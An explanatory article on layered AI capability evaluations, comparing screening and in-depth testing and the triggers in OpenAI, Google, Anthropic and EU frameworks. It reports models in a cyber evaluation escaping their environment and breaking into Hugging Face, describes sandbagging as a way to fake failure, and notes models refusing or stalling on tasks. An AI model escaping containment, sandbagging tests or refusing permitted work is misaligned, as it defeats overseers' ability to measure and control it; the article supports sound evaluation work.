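# Layered AI evaluations and how cheap tests can miss dangerous capabilities

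## What is a layered evaluation, and why test in layers?

A *layered evaluation* is a way of testing AI models in which evaluators use the results of cheap tests to decide whether to run expensive ones. Some writers call it hierarchical or tiered evaluation. The cheap tests, called *screening tests*, are usually automated, and a developer can run them on many versions of a model. The expensive ones are *in-depth tests*, such as a realistic simulated attack or a trial with human participants. A *trigger* is the rule or result that moves a model from screening to in-depth testing. Leading AI companies test models in roughly this way, and the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models includes a version of the idea.

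The tests look for *dangerous capabilities*, and not every impressive skill is one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. If a model explains uranium enrichment, most of the path to a bomb stays as hard as before, because the user still needs centrifuges. But a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws by itself does work that attackers used to need skilled people for. A model can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks, because the user may be malicious.

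Developers and regulators set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a typical example in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*: the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of test and what they cost

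In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) sorts tests for dangerous abilities into automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. In an automated test, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and marking takes little human work. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. For longer tasks, testers add a *harness*, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but most of them measure a *proxy*, an ability that is easy to measure and stands in for the dangerous one. For example, a test might use virology questions as a proxy for the ability to grow a virus, which is a very different task.

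In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They might try to get a model to plan experiments or tell good ideas from bad ones, and then judge how useful its help was. Their judgment depends a lot on who they are and what resources they have.

An *uplift trial* compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. That trial tested knowledge. Testing practical skill also requires a laboratory, and CSIS mentions one such trial with 153 participants.

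The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a model with earlier ones, mostly through automated tests, takes days. Checking whether a model has a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck for attackers takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings are worrying. The Forum gives no figure for uplift trials, which it calls extremely resource intensive. It suggests that developers might run them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of once for every model.

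### Why developers do not simply run everything

Training a model produces a series of intermediate versions, and later fine-tuning produces more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that before a model is released, thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and it may misbehave while still in training. So developers have to test early and often, and they can't repeat a 153-person laboratory trial for each new version.

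Automated tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity work, used 200 of 1,507 tasks because running all of them at every step of development took too many resources.

Cost is one reason to test in layers. Another is that an in-depth test can be hazardous, since a realistic one gives the model tools and something to attack. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

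Contributors to the online forum LessWrong had worried about this kind of accident when it was still hypothetical. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, August 2023) argued for more frequent testing during training. Another post, *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, proposed starting with about 100 hard multiple-choice questions that the model could answer only with a letter from A to D, then loosening the restrictions step by step as long as the scores weren't alarming.

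A commenter on that post pointed out that the restricted tests were cheap anyway, so their results could also show whether fuller testing was worthwhile. The commenter proposed starting with "very cheap qualification evals", chosen so that a model that failed them was very unlikely to have made a leap in ability. Restricted safety tests would run continuously alongside them to show whether thorough testing was safe to attempt, and thorough measurement would begin once a model passed the qualification evals. The comment contains most of what later became layered evaluation, and it notes in brackets the approach's weakness, which is that it relies on the model not faking its failure.

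### The tiered method

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the logic in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy article published in *Science* that February. They start from a rule of European law that a public authority may not impose a heavy burden where a lighter one would achieve as much. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which oversees the largest models, though they write in a personal capacity.

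Mougan and colleagues compare tests by how much they reveal about the risk and how much burden they impose. The burden covers money, computing, staff time and intrusion into the developer's business. If a regulator plots every available test on these two scales and removes each one that another test matches in information at a lower burden, the remaining tests form a frontier. Along it, getting more information always means accepting a greater burden, and the regulator has to choose a point. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the least burdensome tests and moving to more burdensome ones only when the evidence justifies it.

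Evaluators begin with fixed prompts or simple multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails these, they may treat that as enough to rule out elevated risk and stop. They move to more demanding tests if the result is inconclusive, points to higher risk, or shows *saturation*, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. The more demanding tests might use realistic tasks, longer running times and more tools. Evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. If they are unsure whether they have reached that point, the precautionary principle in European law weighs in favour of continuing.

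### A worked example from cybersecurity

Mougan and colleagues give the example of a malicious user who wants a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They set out three published tests. The cheapest is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024); Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article. *HonestCyberEval* uses a copy of Nginx, a widely used web server, in which the organisers of a security competition had planted 14 flaws. The model is given the files that contain a flaw and told what type of error the flaw should cause. It then has up to 15 attempts to write an input that causes the error, with feedback after each failure. A real attacker would not be told which file to look in, so the *Science* article treats the test as a screen, in which failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of risk.

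If the screen's results are concerning, the evaluators could go on to *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test built from software flaws that companies had paid people for reporting. The help given to the model ranges from only the software, in which it must find a flaw itself, to a complete report of the flaw, which it must turn into a working attack. Evaluators can therefore see where in the process a model fails.

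*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the most expensive option, with more than 1,500 past flaws from real software projects. For each flaw, the model must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired version.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ristea and Mavroudis | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
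| Material | 14 planted flaws in one web server | 40 real flaws in 25 systems | 1,507 real flaws in 188 projects |
| What the model receives | The flawed files and the type of error | Anything from the bare software to a full report of the flaw | The software and a short description of the flaw (main task) |
| Best result in the original study | 13 of 14 | 12.5% finding a flaw, 67.5% exploiting a reported one | 22.0%, on a 300-task sample |
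| Published cost | From £1.09 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to $327.46 (GPT-4.5) for all tasks | $44 to $368 in model fees for the discovery tasks, depending on the agent | About $3,000 for a full run without extended reasoning |

The ordering of tests by cost is only approximate, because the price of the model can matter as much as the choice of test. GPT-4.5 cost more on the 14 planted flaws than most agents cost on BountyBench's discovery tasks. Much of BountyBench's expense was human labour. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a single system or task took up to tens of hours of manual work, which people who later run the test don't have to repeat.

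Realism also does not rise steadily from left to right. The *Science* article describes CyberGym as highly realistic, end-to-end discovery and exploitation, but its main task supplies a description of the flaw, often including its approximate location. The task therefore tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and BountyBench's discovery tasks are closer to the malicious-user scenario. CyberGym has an optional setting without the description, and the later *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks that each cover finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw.

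HonestCyberEval can still clear a weak model, but nearly all leading models would go on to the next test. The benchmark was already close to saturation for leading models before anyone proposed it as the first layer. OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 13 of the 14 planted flaws, dates from September 2024, well over a year before the article in *Science*.

### The assumption underneath

Layered evaluation depends on the assumption that a model that fails a simplified task will also fail the real one. This is true if the real attack requires everything the simplified task does and more. Passing the simplified task doesn't show that a model can carry out the real attack, because a model that can exploit a flaw in a file it has been given may still be unable to find the file. Mougan and colleagues argue that a model that fails simplified tasks "convincingly and unambiguously" is unlikely to succeed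 in real conditions.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Yet when evaluators stop testing a model after the first layer, they are inferring from those tests that it is safe. Krueger's objection matters most for models near a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum argues that for a model far below the threshold, even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion.

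The inference works only if the easy task is a necessary step towards the harm. The cyber tests partly support this. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9 percent of CyberGym's flaws with the description and 3.5 percent without it, so the simplified version is easier. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 current projects. GPT-5, which was better at reproducing known flaws, found 22 unknown ones and GPT-4.1 found 7, though this compares only two models.

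In the same study, the best model in the main comparison solved 17.9 percent of the tasks, but the eleven models together solved 27.2 percent because they succeeded on different ones. Models evidently don't all master these tasks in the same order, so a model could fail on 14 flaws in one web server and do well on flaws of another sort. In biology, the necessary step may be even harder to identify. Experts might decide that devising a new threat is the bottleneck, but a model that fails at this could, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

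The model must also perform at its best during the test. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. METR (2024) says that a score should reflect the abilities people could plausibly reach by enhancing the model after its training, since those who misuse it may enhance it too. For example, on the 300-task CyberGym sample, GPT-5 scored 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. o4-mini did poorly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

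A low score shows that a model can't do a task only if the model was trying. *Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Refusing a task also lowers the score, and o1-preview at first declined some tasks that it later solved.

### Where a scheme can go wrong

A layered evaluation can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* occurs when a test flags a safe model as possibly dangerous, and a *miss* occurs when a test passes a dangerous model as safe. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models it flags. A false alarm at the screening stage wastes some money and time, but the in-depth test can correct it. The in-depth test can't correct a miss at that stage, because it is run only on models that the screening test flags.

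Developers therefore tend to set a low *alert threshold*, the score on a screening test at which they examine a model more closely. It is lower than the capability threshold, and the gap between the two, called the *safety buffer*, is meant to allow for progress between full assessments.

Even with a generous buffer, a dangerous model can go undetected if nothing triggers the in-depth tests, perhaps because nobody ran the screening test on that version. The screening test may also measure a proxy that no longer tracks the danger, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. Weak elicitation can leave a capable model's score below the alert threshold, and so can sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Screening tests can also saturate. Once every new model scores above the alert threshold, the tests can't rule any of them out, and every model needs the in-depth testing that screening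 was meant to reduce.

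## What makes developers and regulators move from cheap tests to expensive ones?

Developers and regulators have no common rule for deciding when a model needs in-depth testing. OpenAI compares a model's scores with thresholds it set in advance. Google considers how much a model has changed since its last full assessment, as Anthropic used to do with numerical criteria. The European Union first looks at how much computing was used to train the model. Each scheme also has written exceptions that let a model reach users without in-depth testing, or with only a similar model's results to support it.

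### OpenAI: scores and an advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

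The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, separates screening tests from in-depth ones. OpenAI said advances in reasoning had let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up. The screening tests, called "scalable evaluations", are automated and measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The in-depth tests, called "deep dives", include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators.

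Before any testing, OpenAI decides whether the framework applies. It covers a new or updated release that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold for which OpenAI doesn't already have safeguards. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release counts. An agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) also counts if it substantially advances what agents can do, even if only employees will use it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides unclear cases.

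OpenAI runs all the scalable evaluations on a covered model before release and gives the advisory group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If no score crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the High capability threshold and recommend no further action. The group can instead ask for a deep dive, which OpenAI considers appropriate when the group needs more evidence.

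A high score therefore doesn't automatically start an in-depth test. The group may go straight to safeguards, which is somewhat inconvenient if the model turns out to be harmless but doesn't let a dangerous one through. Even when scores suggest that a model is near Critical, the group can decide when to request a deep dive. A low score is more worrying, because the group can end its review based on the cheap tests alone. OpenAI says that periodic deep dives should validate the scalable evaluations, but the framework doesn't specify how often. If OpenAI runs deep dives mainly on models with high scores, it will learn little about how often the cheap tests miss dangerous capabilities.

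Some models can leave the process before they reach the advisory group. Under a footnote in the framework, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantizes from one it has already judged to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantizing means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run.) The footnote mentions safety measures, not tests, but OpenAI attached it to the list of releases that the framework covers, so it probably leaves most of these models untested too.

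This exemption saves much repeated work, since a compressed copy of a safe model is usually no more capable than the original. The framework still covers derived models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI would need a test or a user report to discover an increase it didn't expect.

The framework can also miss risks from unreleased models. OpenAI applies it during development only if it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, and then picks a suitable intermediate version to test. If the forecast underestimates the risk, OpenAI doesn't test the model under the framework during development.

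The advisory group's power is also limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The company's board can reverse that decision, and one of its committees can review it. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if their help is "available and feasible".

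### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dates from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds that its writers had only imagined. OpenAI had recently found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

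The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The decision concerned monitoring rather than testing, but it worked like a trigger, because OpenAI used an estimate of the model's ability to decide how much scrutiny it needed. The company has since made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all models at or above a set level of capability.

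Astra went through something close to the layered process. In early August OpenAI paused some of the work on it after a first assessment suggested that it might be Critical. OpenAI then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Restricting work before the fuller evidence arrived was safer than waiting for it. OpenAI's 2025 framework had said that the company expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI announced the rewrite only two weeks before it gave Astra that rating. In November it gave the same rating to a specialised model for finding and exploiting software flaws, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

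OpenAI's later statements suggest where the rewrite is heading. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risk. OpenAI said it was still building towards safety cases and was working on a framework to codify the practice.

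OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages, research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model can move to the next one. This goes further than the April 2025 text, which concentrates on release. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which makes the group's involvement seem optional. The finished rewrite doesn't appear to have been published by then, so the April 2025 text is still the best public guide to how a score leads to a deep dive at OpenAI.

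### Google: has the model changed enough?

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, calls its main capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, for significant but not severe harm.

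Google does a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Later versions get one only if they have changed enough. To check this, Google examines various versions of the model after a run of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one. It considers the model's origin, size, data types and general benchmark scores, then compares the model with the last version that had a full assessment.

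The fixed baseline is a strength of the scheme because small improvements accumulate until Google has to deal with them. If Google compared each version only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single step looking important.

Google does a new assessment only if a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To help judge the second condition, it may run light-weight versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for specific threats. Because these are optional, the decision depends heavily on general benchmarks. A model that had improved at one dangerous skill and little else might not show a material change on them.

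The full assessment also centres on the early warning evaluations. Google sets alert thresholds and may base them on test results, expert judgment and other information. If AI progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but Google may move the alert threshold instead if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means that Google decides whether the threshold its own model reached was in the right place.

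Google may also skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not identify this function more precisely. This exception can apply even to a model that has reached a critical level, although Google then requires a safety case. For models that are not at the frontier, Google says only that it may check for a material change. The fixed requirement for a full assessment applies only to external releases, though Google separately assesses some high-risk internal uses.

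### The Gemini cyber alert

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes an alert in detail. Google published the report under version 3 of the framework, which already used alert thresholds and critical levels.

Google first tried to work out what would make a model dangerous to defenders. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into stages, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. One or two specialists per case estimated what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. Google then used this analysis to interpret the model's test results, because it was concerned with how much cheaper a model could make such an attack.

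The test consisted of challenges that Google designed for the skill level of an experienced security professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version. In the second version, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google recorded that the model had met the alert threshold but not reached the critical level, judged it acceptable for release and said it would keep deploying safeguards against misuse.

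Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the alert threshold, and Google had confirmed that both were below the critical level. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. An alert that every new flagship sets off can still prompt an investigation each time, but it no longer helps Google decide which models to investigate.

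Gemini 3 Pro had nearly saturated the first set of challenges, so the published case that it is below the critical level relies heavily on the second set. A layered scheme should move to harder tasks at this point. Still, the result of 0 out of 13 on the second set is hard to interpret, because a model that fails at the last step of every challenge gets the same score as one that fails at the first. An outsider can't tell from that score how much more a model would have to improve before it started to succeed.

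In the same report, Google relies partly on tests of related models to assess the final version of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier, similar version, and the outside testers also worked with an earlier version. Google found no material change in the final version, so it ran only limited extra tests as a precaution. For laboratory evidence, it considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying results from an older generation requires a larger assumption than applying results from a nearly identical version, and Google presents the trial only as a useful signal.

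Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model was at the critical level, but later concluded that it was not. Between that model and Gemini 3 Pro, Google revised its framework to focus on the additional harm a model might cause in the real world and less on capability by itself. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, although it scored notably higher than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

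Google has a reasonable argument for this change. Its expert red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave enough detail to act on, and a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't contradict that. But the alert went off for one model and not for a successor that did as well or better on these benchmarks. An outsider can't tell from the published results how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the new way of judging them.

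By October 2026, decisions depended less on cheap tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the report is 217 pages long and notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

### Anthropic: from a multiple to a judgment

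The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, had the most explicit trigger of any major developer's policy. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment only to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in relevant risk areas showed a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

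Effective compute combines the amount of compute used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose Anthropic trains a new model with twice the compute of the last fully assessed one, using methods that get 1.5 times as much out of each unit. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is below the trigger. If it grows by another factor of 1.5 with the next model, the total is 4.5 and a comprehensive assessment is due. Small gains accumulate because the baseline, as at Google, is the last fully assessed model.

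The six-month rule covered improvements that Anthropic had no good way of measuring, such as better prompts and tools. A deadline like this is crude, but it works even when every measurement of capability is wrong. Its weakness is that a model could improve considerably in month two and not get a comprehensive assessment until month six.

If a model met neither condition, the policy called for no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment anyway. That assessment had to include tests linked to plausible routes to harm, a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and a forecast of whether later improvements might take the model over a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether Anthropic had shown that the model was far enough below that threshold.

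The third version, from February 2026, moved away from this sequence. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which discuss the dangers of its models together with the safeguards against them. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that it considers "significantly more capable" than those the latest report covers, it must explain how the model affects that report's analysis. Whether the explanation requires new in-depth tests depends on the argument Anthropic needs to make.

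The new trigger lets Anthropic respond to an improvement that a compute estimate would miss, and a report on several models together can include risks that a single score does not capture. But outsiders have less to check. Someone who knew the effective compute of two models could work out whether version 2 required a comprehensive assessment. Under the new trigger, reasonable people could disagree about whether a model is significantly more capable, and a developer in a hurry to release it has an interest in deciding that it is not.

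### The European Union: computing first, then comparison

The EU's AI Act first screens general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, without testing the models themselves. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model's capabilities are high enough to pose a *systemic risk*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. This first layer is very cheap because developers can estimate the number before training ends, but a model's ability doesn't depend on training compute alone.

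A developer whose model exceeds the limit may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. It can also apply the rules to a model below the limit by designating it as posing systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their legal duties. A developer that signs it carries out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. It also runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's life at trigger points it defines itself. These might be dates, amounts of computing, stages of development or changes in who can use the model. Worrying results should lead the developer to assess the risk in more depth.

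OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer has put the Code into practice. OpenAI writes that it may conduct lighter-touch evaluations "from time to time", such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. It uses the results to decide whether the model needs more safeguards and whether it must update its Model Report, which records its risk assessment. The release of an update is a clear event that someone could check, but a reason to believe that the risk has changed is much less clear and may not arise until someone has run a test.

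OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The one-month exception avoids a report that would soon be out of date, but planned releases can slip. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

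The category of similarly safe or safer models reduces a developer's evaluation work the most. Under the Code, a developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and must have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. If it qualifies, the developer no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk. The choice of benchmarks is very important because a light-weight comparison can remove one of the more expensive parts of the assessment.

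Harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, largely bypasses testing before release. OpenAI considers that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with it, and describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI's governance framework also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model might therefore need attention under the legal framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

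Developers do most of this work themselves, but the AI Act also lets the European AI Office evaluate a model. The Office may do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, or when the developer hasn't provided enough information to judge whether it is complying with the law. The Office can therefore start an in-depth test even if the developer thinks none is needed, whereas under the three company frameworks the company decides.

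### What would happen to a modified model?

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer judges a large model safe and then fine-tunes it on thousands of laboratory protocols. The new model is much better at explaining why an experiment failed but no better at anything else.

OpenAI's footnote on derived models would exempt a derived model whose one new strength was biology, unless the company had reason to believe that the model's capability had risen significantly. The choice of training data might be reason enough, if the people applying the exemption knew about it. Google would check for a material change, but scores on general benchmarks might hardly change, and the light-weight threat tests that could reveal the problem are optional. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, automated biology tests might have detected the improvement. If the gain was less than fourfold, Anthropic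 could have waited up to six months to do a comprehensive assessment, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened. Under version 3, Anthropic would have to decide whether one new strength made the model significantly more capable.

In the EU, the release could prompt a lighter evaluation. The model would not qualify as similarly safe if the benchmarks included laboratory troubleshooting, but it might if they covered only textbook biology. Under every scheme, a cheap test of the right skill would probably bring the model to somebody's attention, but none of the rules guarantees that anyone would run it.

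| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025), rewrite announced August 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2 (October 2024), then 3 (February 2026) | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| First layer | Automated scalable evaluations | Check for material capability change; optional light-weight threat tests | Version 2: preliminary assessment. Version 3: comparison with models in the latest Risk Report | Training compute, then lighter-touch evaluations |
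| Trigger | Advisory group wants more evidence, usually after reading the scores | First external release, or a material change that could undermine the earlier risk decision | Version 2: fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements. Version 3: a "significantly more capable" model | More than 10^25 operations; later, trigger points that the developer defines |
| Next layer | Deep dive | Critical capability assessment; after an alert, closer analysis and a response plan | Version 2: comprehensive assessment. Version 3: new risk analysis | Full risk assessment; possible evaluation by the AI Office |
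| Who decides | Advisory group recommends, company leadership decides, board can reverse | An internal governance function | Version 2: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3: Anthropic judges whether the trigger applies | Developer for its own assessments; Commission for designation; AI Office for its own evaluations |
| Ways past in-depth testing | No plausible chance of reaching a threshold; derived from a model below High; scores below indicative thresholds; safeguards applied without a deep dive | No material change; change judged not to affect the risk decision; low-risk release; model not at the frontier | Version 2: below both triggers. Version 3: not judged significantly more capable | Below the compute limit and not designated; successful argument against systemic risk; "similarly safe or safer" model, which needs no outside evaluators for that risk |

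## How many dangerous models can a two-layer scheme miss?

A two-layer scheme catches a dangerous model only if the screening test flags it and the in-depth test then finds the danger. The scheme's sensitivity, meaning the share of all dangerous models it catches, is therefore a product:

scheme's sensitivity = screening test's sensitivity × in-depth test's sensitivity on flagged models

The second factor can't be more than 1, so the scheme never catches a larger share of dangerous models than the screening test flags.

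Doctors call this arrangement serial testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the same formula and describes the usual order. A highly sensitive test comes first, so that few infected people are missed, and those who test positive then take a second test that rarely gives false alarms. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that if the first test has poor sensitivity, so does the whole sequence, however good the second test is. This is awkward for AI developers because the cheap test comes first, so it is the one that most needs to be sensitive.

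### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 model versions, of which 10 are dangerous. (All the numbers here are invented.) The screening test flags 80 percent of dangerous versions and 10 percent of safe ones. It therefore flags 8 dangerous versions and 9 safe ones, and the developer runs the in-depth test on all 17. If the in-depth test catches 90 percent of the dangerous versions it is run on, the scheme catches 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 of them on average. Of the 2.8 it misses, 2 never had an in-depth test, so even with a perfect in-depth test the scheme would catch only 8.

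That is a good result for 17 in-depth tests. A random selection of 17 versions would include 1.7 dangerous ones on average, and the in-depth test would catch about 1.5 of them. Testing all 100 versions in depth would catch 9. The layered scheme catches four-fifths as many with about a sixth of the in-depth tests.

Passing the screening test lowers the chance that a version is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent, because 2 of the 83 versions that pass are dangerous. Whether that is low enough depends on what a dangerous version could do.

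The developer could flag more dangerous versions by lowering the alert threshold, which widens the safety buffer, but it would also flag more safe ones. If sensitivity rose to 95 percent and the false alarm rate to 30 percent, the developer would catch about 8.6 dangerous versions, 1.4 more than before, but it would run 36.5 in-depth tests on average, doubling its testing costs.

These averages can hide how misses cluster. Versions of one model are similar, so a screening test that misses one dangerous version will probably miss its near copies. An average of 2 misses in 10 could mean that a developer catches all ten dangerous versions four times out of five and misses all ten the rest of the time.

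The second factor in the formula is the in-depth test's sensitivity on *flagged* models, which can differ from its sensitivity on all models. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Suppose the in-depth test would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous versions if the developer ran it on all of them. The scheme catches 8 if the screening test also missed the remaining version, and 7 if the screening test flagged it. The overlap makes little difference here because the first layer already limits the total to 8.

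### When two screening tests miss the same models

Overlap matters far more if the developer adds a second screening test and lets either test trigger in-depth testing. Suppose the new test has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the old one. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, both miss a dangerous version 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. The first layer's sensitivity rises to 96 percent. At least one test flags 19 percent of the safe versions, so the developer runs about 27 in-depth tests and catches 8.6 dangerous versions.

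If the two tests miss exactly the same dangerous versions, sensitivity stays at 80 percent. The new test might also raise false alarms on safe versions that the other test passes, in which case the developer would run about 25 in-depth tests and still catch the same 7.2 dangerous versions.

| Scheme | In-depth tests | Dangerous versions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth tests on 17 random versions | 17 | 1.5 |
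| One screening test | 17 | 7.2 |
| One screening test, perfect in-depth test | 17 | 8.0 |
| Two screening tests, independent errors | about 27 | 8.6 |
| Two screening tests, identical errors | 17 | 7.2 |
| In-depth tests on every version | 100 | 9.0 |

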